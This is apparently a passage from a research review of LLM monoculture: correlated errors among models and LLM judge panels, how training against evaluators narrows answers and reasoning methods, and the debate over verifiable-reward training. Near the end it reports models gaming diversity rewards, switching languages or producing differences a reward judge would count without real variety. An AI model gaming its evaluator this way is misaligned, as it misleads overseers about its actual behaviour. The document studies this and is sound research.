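The models in these two studies are now old, but newer ones still fail on the same problems. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, so no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those. That is 5.2% of the problems, about twice the rate their pairwise correlations would predict, though with so few cases the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

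How often models fail together also depends on the form of the question. Among 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, Chen found none that all the models got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on ten. A lucky guess among four options can hide a shared gap in knowledge, so multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often models fail together in ordinary use. But a panel of LLM judges graded the written answers, so some of the ten failures might be grading errors.

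### What panels of LLM judges add

The usual remedy for one judge's bias is a panel of judges from different companies. Kohli (2026) tested this remedy in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors would never raise that figure above about 2.6.

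The nine-judge panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Even unanimity was weak evidence. The judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

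Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. If 55 people say that two sentences are unrelated and 45 say that they contradict each other, nine models that choose "contradiction" all count as wrong. The models did choose "contradiction" more often than people did, which suggests a shared standard more than nine failures of reasoning. The nine evaluators would still amount to one, but the finding would be less damning. Kohli therefore also used a test in which judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice is fixed. The effective number was again about two, and the panel scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%.

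Kohli estimated that ten people would count as about 5.8 independent judges on the sentence pairs. The comparison probably favours people, because Kohli drew their labels at random from the same pool that supplied the answer key.

Larger panels hardly help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 judges questions from the same three collections that Kohli used and found that the panel amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The number also depends on what the panel is for. At reproducing how people split, such as 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for the third, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the collection. Measured by the variety of their departures from the human split, they were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. This higher figure doesn't mean the judges were more accurate, since they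 can be wrong in many different directions.

A panel with a small effective number of judges can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judges, each combining a model with a set of instructions. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new model helped more than giving an old one new instructions.

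Whether a panel beats its best member depends partly on whether the members are equally good. Chen tested every possible group of three from a pool of 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Combining different models of similar accuracy, however, beat repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. Li and colleagues found that strong judges can also be redundant. In panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, replacing one or two with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

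A judge built on a different design can still share the errors of LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven sets of criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The human raters may have followed conventions that were not in the rubric, which would explain some of this but would not make the two kinds of judge independent.

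A second checker with less correlated errors may also fail to reduce shared mistakes if it is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues studied false claims that two models both accept, the kind of mistake a second checker is supposed to catch. If the models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, then both accept a false claim at the rate pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. Both accept 4.2% of them if the correlation is 0.36, and 3.3% if it is 0.26. If the correlation is 0.26 but the second model accepts 15% of false claims, both accept 4.3%.

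Their measurements showed much the same thing. The team used two methods to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With both, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. With one method, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In a separate analysis of the models' ordinary text answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

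### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

All these results compare real models with hypothetical independent ones, so they depend on an assumption about how independent models would behave. Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that such models, when wrong, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. In practice, one wrong option is often much more likely to be chosen than the others, such as the sum you get if you forget to carry the one, so two models with nothing in common might both choose it.

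*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) criticises a line of research that Garg and Raghavan helped to start. It reanalyses the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which predicts each response from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. It also allows for how tempting each wrong option is. The correlation left over after these predictions is far smaller than in the earlier studies, and for some pairs of models it goes from strongly positive to slightly negative.

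This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the method estimates how difficult the questions are from the models themselves. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it is most complete. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once the team added models from other companies, some of which could answer the supposedly hard questions. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

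In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that seemed to follow the models' origins, such as who had contributed them and which family they came from. The clusters did not follow overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They conclude that this data does show some monoculture but that the Helm data is inconclusive, perhaps because its models are too similar to one another.

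The objection also applies less to Kohli's result, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which does not depend on the models. On the main set of sentence pairs, difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall when divided into three levels, and 13.5% when divided into ten. On the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7. However, questions that are easy for people can be hard for models, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect difficulty.

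The cause of the correlation makes little difference to how far a reader should trust a panel's verdict. Nine judges who fail together because a question is hard are no more reliable than nine who fail together because they learned from the same text, and their votes should not count as nine separate pieces of evidence in either case. But the cause does affect the remedy. If the judges share a blind spot from their training, a judge with a different background may see what they miss. If the question is hard for everyone, another opinion will add little, and it is better to look for new evidence or use a different kind of check, such as running the code or repeating the experiment.

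## How an evaluator narrows a model's answers

Models can stop giving answers that evaluators undervalue. Some of this loss happens before training, when developers combine several raters' opinions into one label.

### Majority labels

Suppose ten people label each of 100 online comments, and on every comment six choose "acceptable" and four choose "offensive". A majority vote labels all 100 acceptable, so if the same four people dissented every time, their opinions had no effect on the labels. The finished dataset records only the majority label, and a model trained on it learns that the comments are plainly acceptable.

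*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenisation" for the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement while people design, evaluate or align an AI system. Averaging numerical ratings loses less disagreement than voting, since a minority still moves the average a little. But the loss can begin before ratings are combined, if a company recruits few raters from the group that a question concerns, and it becomes hard to reverse if the published dataset gives only the final labels.

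Ignoring dissenters can make a model less accurate as well as less fair, because they are sometimes the people who know most. Someone who speaks a dialect, for example, can tell a friendly insult from a hostile one. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite moderation models that wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

A majority vote does no harm when it removes noise, such as the label of a rater who misread the instructions, but it can also remove knowledge. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the minority disagreed, and nobody can learn that from a dataset of final labels.

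This problem differs from monoculture because it can occur inside a single system. For example, two companies that moderate posts in different countries could each follow the local majority. Their errors would hardly correlate, but each system would still lose the local minority's view. Adding independent evaluators does not fix this if they all learned from majority labels.

### From scores to probabilities

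Training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often a model gives an answer. The usual method rewards the model for a high average score and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that the scorer wrongly rates highly. A number b sets the strength of the penalty.

Write p₀(y) for the original probability of an answer y, p(y) for its new probability and s(y) for its score. Training tries to make this total as large as possible:

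Σ p(y) s(y) − b Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

At the best possible p, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This is only true if s(y) − b ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(s(y)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(s/b).

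If two answers start at 50% each and one scores 0.1 higher, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp(0.1/b). When b is 0.05, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, and the split becomes 88 to 12. When b is 0.02, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148, and the split becomes 99 to 1. Users will then hardly ever see the second answer, even though it scored almost as high as the first.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety is built into this goal, and that a better training algorithm would only achieve the goal more exactly. "Mode collapse" usually means that a model settles on one or a few answers when many would do. They note that setting b to 0.001 effectively leaves a single answer.

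*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. But with a score gap of 0.1 and a b of 0.001, the weaker answer's probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, too small for it to appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising the average score, and that the penalty only counteracts it. Without any penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time.

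If two answers get equal scores, the formula keeps their original proportions. A verifier that gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 therefore removes errors without changing the balance among correct answers. This also means that rare correct answers don't gain on common ones. If two correct answers start at 99% and 1% of the total, their ratio stays 99 to 1 whatever the value of b. With b at 0.05, the rare answer would need to score 0.23 higher (b × ln 99) to become as likely as the common one.

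The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Real training stops earlier and explores only some of the possible answers, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### The pull of familiar text

Giving equally good answers equal scores would protect variety on questions with many good answers, but human raters may not do this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more inclined to judge a statement true when it is easy to read.

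The team tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. It measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, one not trained further as an assistant, assigned to the text. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The team modelled an answer's perceived helpfulness as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of this probability, and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far above zero.

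Equally correct answers may still differ in other ways. Familiar wording is often clearer, and a rater can reasonably reward clarity, so some of the measured preference could be for real quality.

Whatever its source, the preference for familiar answers compounds with the effect of training. With the extra term in the formula, the new probabilities of equally good answers are proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/b. Suppose two equally good metaphors start at 60% and 40%, and α is 0.1. If b is 0.05, the power is 3 and the split becomes 77% to 23%. If b is 0.02, the power is 6 and the split becomes 92% to 8%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would also predict their taste for the familiar.

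The less typical answers are still in the model to some extent. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. *Verbalized Sampling* instead has the user ask for five jokes and the probability of each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Asking for probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse.

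### The best of several drafts

An evaluator can also narrow a model's answers without any training. A system can have the model write several drafts, use the evaluator to score each one, and show the user only the draft with the highest score.

Suppose each of a model's drafts is equally likely to take either of two approaches, and the user sees only the draft that scores highest. If the scorer always puts the first approach slightly ahead, the user sees the second only when every draft takes it. The chance of that is 1 in 16 with four drafts and 1 in 65,536 with sixteen. The size of the gap in score doesn't matter, because only the ranking determines which draft is shown. If the scores were partly random, the answers would narrow less, since the second approach would sometimes win by luck.

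Selection can also help an unusual answer. If the model takes a third approach in only 5% of its drafts and the scorer rates that approach highest, the user will see it 56% of the time when the scorer chooses from sixteen drafts. The effect therefore depends on which answers the scorer favours. If it favours the same answers as typical raters, selection will add to the narrowing caused by training, and a developer who then trains the model on the winning drafts will build that narrowing into the model.

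### How alike the answers are

The largest study of similarity between models' answers is *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the river and weaver examples described earlier. The team selected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. More than half asked for creative writing, and about 15% asked for ideas.

The team tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each of the 25 gave 50 answers to each of 100 of the queries. The team turned each answer into a list of numbers, using a program designed to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and then scored how close the lists were. A score of 1 is the closest match, and answers to unrelated queries usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8.

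Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases in their advertisements for an iPhone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

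The study then collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item, some rating one answer and others comparing two. It compared these judgements with the scores of reward models and LLM judges, and with the probabilities that language models gave the answers. All three matched the average human judgement less well where people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a small error can put nearly equal answers in the wrong order. A careful human rater would therefore match the average rating less well too. But the drop still matters for training. If people consider two answers equally good and a reward model scores them 0.1 apart, training will push the model towards the higher-scoring one for no good reason.

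The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the study's models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a method of choosing words meant to increase variety. So the answers are more alike than the shared prompt explains, but by much less than a comparison with unrelated queries suggests. "Time" was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

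Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since compared models with people. Answers by different people to the same prompts had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers by different models and 0.857 for repeated answers by one model. People repeat each other a good deal, but models' answers were more alike than people's in every language the study evaluated. Switching models still gives a user more variety than asking the same one again.

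### What the answers leave out

A similarity score does not show which answers are missing. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, instead measure coverage, which is the share of all valid answers to a question that a model gives. Coverage distinguishes a wider range of valid answers from rewording and mistakes, but measuring it requires a list of valid answers.

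One test compared models' answers to questions such as "Write about a famous physicist" with Wikipedia's lists. Over 100 samples, models named only about 6% of the physicists listed, and Einstein came up most often. A low figure is partly to be expected, because random choices from a list of 500 names would be expected to cover only 18% of them in 100 tries, and a request for a "famous" physicist is a good reason to choose Einstein. A smaller test gives stronger evidence of narrowing. In ten answers to questions of this kind, the models averaged between 1.9 and four different valid names, while random choices from a long list would give nearly ten.

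The team also distinguishes a model's default answers from those a persistent user can get. Models gave many more names when told which ones they had already used and asked for another. In the most extreme case, the default answers covered only about a hundredth of the names this questioning could recover. However, 22% of the requests for a new name produced no new valid one, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result by rewording the metaphor prompt. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

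A model can sometimes describe the right spread of answers and still not produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which each option should come up equally often. More than 94% of the responses gave the same option.

An answer can also mention many considerations without representing many points of view. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared models' book reviews with readers' reviews on Goodreads. They sorted sentences by subject, such as the plot or the writing, then grouped whole reviews by their mix of subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5, told to write as a different person each time, covered 98% of the readers' subjects but only 34% of the groups. A set of readers' reviews held back for comparison covered 97.6% of the groups. The measure is coarse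 because there were only five groups, but the star ratings also suggest that the models expressed a narrower range of opinion. The standard deviation was 1.30 stars for readers' ratings and 0.57 for those GPT-4.1 gave without special instructions.

### Ratings or shared text

Models may give a narrow range of answers because they were trained on much of the same text, rather than because of evaluators. "Time is a river" was a common metaphor long before evaluators rated model outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* does not establish the cause. The best evidence of the cause comes from models whose developers release copies from each stage of training.

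In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied two model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Developers first train the base model to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and then to earn rewards for correct ones. The models' answers were already very similar after the imitation stage, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

The team then looked for the same patterns in base models, which had not been trained on ratings. When a base model completed the sentence "time is", its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. But when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, one comparison dominated even without training on ratings. The base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of completions, and the base version of OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%.

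It was also hard to teach a model a new favourite metaphor. Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per subject to a small set of training examples. Metaphors that the model already favoured became more common, reaching between 48% and 92% of its answers. Comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, although the team could teach the model one by repeating it five to seven times. The team concludes that training reveals and amplifies existing preferences more than it creates them. It tested only five subjects, with one small model and under 1,000 training examples, so the conclusion may not hold for commercial training, which uses far more examples.

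In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested three versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned to reason before answering, and the Instruct version learned to answer directly. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages of post-training and learned only from rewards. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

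| Version | Imitating examples | Learning preferences | Learning from rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Training on preferences accounts for about a third of Instruct's loss of diversity and very little of Think's. The two are hard to compare because Instruct started from a copy of Think that had finished its first stage of training. The main difference Karouzos and colleagues point to is that Think's training examples came from two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

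Other models lose variety at other points in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training by imitation preserved diversity but training on preferences destroyed it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training examples. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found large differences between models. Ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.3 groups for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.6 for the version trained as an assistant. The averages for assistants from Meta and Mistral were 7.3 and 7.9, but these were not compared with their own base models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the data they should have matched.

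These comparisons probably understate the influence of evaluators, because the examples a model imitates are often written by other models. Think learned from examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had already been trained with rewards. Text collected from the internet in recent years also contains chatbots' answers, which may be partly why a base model changes its style after "Sure! Happy to help". An evaluator's preferences can therefore pass from one model to the next without appearing as ratings in the second model's training.

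Shared training text still seems to be a large part of the explanation, at least for metaphors. It makes some answers more likely than others, and the formula shows how scores can then make a likely answer dominate. Different text might only change which answer dominates.

### Losing bad answers

Evaluation is meant to remove bad answers, and a base model's varied answers include many arithmetic mistakes. A fall in diversity might therefore be a sign that training worked.

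Karouzos and colleagues tested this objection on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the variety among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones alone. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. This was nearly true on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where less than 10% of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The share remaining was 38% on another programming test, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Removing errors therefore explains most of the loss on some tasks and little of it on others.

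Narrowing can also select a bad answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, every model was less accurate when its most frequent answer out of 16 was used than when its single most probable answer was used, because the models had converged on the misconceptions.

Stories are a harder case. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of their variety on story prompts, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. Most readers would presumably choose the better story and not miss the variety. But the judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not mark a story down for having the same plot as many others, and if it favours familiar text, as people do, it will overrate conventional stories.

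Contested questions have no answer key that researchers could use to tell lost errors from lost opinions. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and disputed subjects. Karouzos and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from this figure which views disappeared, if any. A model can express every position in the same style, or drop a position while still varying its style. Think's answers still contradicted one another, which could mean that it preserved several views or that it was inconsistent.

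The objection also assumes that a developer must accept less variety to get rid of bad answers. GX-Chen and colleagues tried a method that changes the scores of answers that pass a standard of quality. It raises the scores of the rare ones just enough to offset their low starting probability, so that training favours all the passing answers equally. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the method relies on the evaluator to decide which answers pass, so it doesn't help a sound answer that the evaluator has marked as bad.

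## How an evaluator narrows a model's reasoning

Evaluators can narrow the methods a model uses as well as the answers it gives. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) discusses a school arithmetic problem. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but he bakes 15 more than he meant to. He drops 5 and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? One pupil works backwards, adding 5 to 110 to get 115, subtracting 15 to get 100, and halving that to get 50. Another calls last year's number x and solves (2x + 15) − 5 = 110. Both methods are valid and give 50, but an evaluator may treat them differently.

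### Results, steps and style

A result checker compares only the final answer with the answer key. It accepts any method that ends at 50, however unfamiliar, but also bad reasoning that gets there by luck. For example, a pupil who doubles the five dropped cookies, subtracts the result from 110 and halves the remainder also gets 50, though there is no good reason for those steps.

A step checker reads the working, so it should catch that mistake. Whether it accepts an unfamiliar method depends on how it checks each step. A proof checker applies fixed rules of inference, so a strange step passes if the rules allow it. A human marker or an LLM judge has to understand the step, and may fail a valid method because they can't follow it or because they expect the working to resemble a reference solution.

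Style grading assesses how an argument reads. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge compare two models' working on the same problem and choose the clearer and more coherent one, and they reported this separately from whether the answers were right. Clear working is valuable because people can check it. But familiar methods are usually easier to read, so a grader that counts clarity towards the correctness score will tend to penalise unfamiliar methods.

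Fixed templates carry a similar risk. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) warn in *From annotation to reasoning* that such templates may reward compliance and verbosity. They write about literature, and one of their examples is a Karen Blixen story that compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader may connect the image with her approaching death, while another may find it gently comic. Under a template that required three quotations and a counterargument, a weak essay on either reading could pass, and a strong one that argued closely from a single passage could fail. The warning is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

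### One attempt or many

Result checking is the basis of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight. A verifier scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this narrows what a model can solve, even though the verifier ignores the method and so should allow different approaches.

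The argument turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose model A solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, A scores 45% and B scores 30%. With two attempts, B leads by 51% to 49.5%. With ten, B scores 97% and A scores 50%, because extra attempts don't help A on the problems it never solves.

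A is the better choice for someone who sees one answer and can't check it, while B is better for someone with a proof checker that can pick out the one good proof among ten attempts.

### The dispute over verifiable rewards

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that training makes real models less like B and more like A. They compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the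 share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training a model against an evaluator helps it find solutions it could already reach, but makes it unable to find some others. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions could solve more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts.

With enough attempts, though, a base model may reach some right answers by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was sound too. An LLM assessed the reasoning, and the team checked the LLM's reliability by hand. On this measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

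They also proved that rewarding right answers can favour sound reasoning even if the verifier checks only the answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time. If half the attempts are sound, the average reward is 0.55. Sound attempts then average 0.35 above this and unsound ones 0.35 below, so training tends to reinforce the sound ones. However, the proof covers only the overall share of sound reasoning, which can rise even as the model narrows to a single sound method.

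Luck is unlikely to explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They checked the working by hand on 25 school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance. But 25 problems is a small sample, and luck may matter more on harder mathematics.

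Another reply is that most training runs are too short. The ProRL method trains for longer on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model, the earlier version of the model that training penalises it for moving away from. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, ProRL kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others. Tang and colleagues found that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt score kept climbing.

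A fall in pass@k can also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, if that is close to its true success rate. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, the model learned to solve some problems it had failed on all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

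Longer training also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, with little gain in accuracy. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) holds that without outside exploration, training mainly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already produce. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that learning hard problems can extend what a model solves, but the model forgets easier ones in the process. In a small test described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The developers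 cancelled a longer run because of this result, though they had not tried ProRL's method.

It now seems that this training can sometimes teach a model to solve new problems, but the evidence better supports the weaker claim that ordinary training often narrows the range of a model's reasoning. Much of this evidence comes from fairly small open models, however, because outsiders cannot compare the largest commercial models with their base versions.

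### How methods disappear

A model can keep solving a problem while losing all but one of its methods, and pass@k will not show the loss. On the cookie problem, Zhou and Li found that a base model worked backwards in 10 of 64 attempts. After training with verifiable rewards, the model never worked backwards, and 53 attempts used the same algebraic equation.

They measured this more exactly with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24, because a program can list every valid solution. Early in one training run, the model found 33.7% of the valid solutions within 320 attempts per problem. By the end it found 11.1%, although its success rate on a single attempt had risen from 5.1% to 28.5%. The share also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on the 58 problems the model could solve at both points, so the loss was not limited to problems it could no longer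 solve.

The verifier accepted every valid solution throughout, and the formula in the previous section predicts that equally scored answers keep their original proportions. But in real training, a model learns only from the attempts it happens to make. If it uses a method 1% of the time, about 92% of batches of eight attempts will not include that method. Successful attempts with a common method make that method more common, and Zhou and Li argue that small early differences grow this way.

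The model had mostly stopped starting the other solutions, but it could still often finish them. The team picked out 28 opening moves that the model had used early in training and never used in 320 attempts at the end. When they supplied the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the trained model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than before. Asking it for a different method made little difference, so an ordinary user would probably not recover the missing solutions.

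Models trained in other ways kept more methods. OLMo 3, which was trained on examples and preferences before verifiable rewards, still worked backwards on the cookie problem in six of 64 attempts and got the right answer every time. In Countdown, a model trained to imitate one solution per problem found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new problems, while one trained to imitate eight per problem found 76.6%.

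### Rewarding variety

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called DARLING, which multiplies an attempt's score for quality by a score for how much it differs from the others. A wrong answer gets no reward, however unusual it is. A trained classifier identifies which attempts are essentially the same. Suppose eight attempts at the cookie problem all succeed, six with algebra and two by working backwards. Each algebraic attempt differs from two of the others and each backward attempt differs from six, so each backward attempt gets three times the reward before any rescaling.

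On four sets of competition problems, DARLING beat ordinary training of a four-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.5 percentage points with one attempt and 7.6 points with 128 attempts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. Rewarding unusual wording instead of different solutions worked badly. The model often earned the reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

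A model that solves more problems in 128 attempts may not be using more approaches. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined other training methods, which reward differences in wording, equations or meaning. They used an LLM judge to group correct solutions by approach, after testing it against human labels. In 16 correct solutions to a problem, a small base model used an average of 2.30 approaches. Ordinary training cut this to 1.79, and the methods that reward differences left it between 1.52 and 1.88. In one case, about four-fifths of the added variety in wording came from solutions that shared an approach.

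They then rewarded the model for using approaches that an LLM judge classed as different, but variety fell. A separate judge, which had no part in training, found an average of only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches. The judge that supplied the rewards measured a much smaller decline, so the model had apparently learned to produce differences that this judge would count. A reward for variety can therefore fail in the same way as a reward for quality, because both depend on an evaluator.

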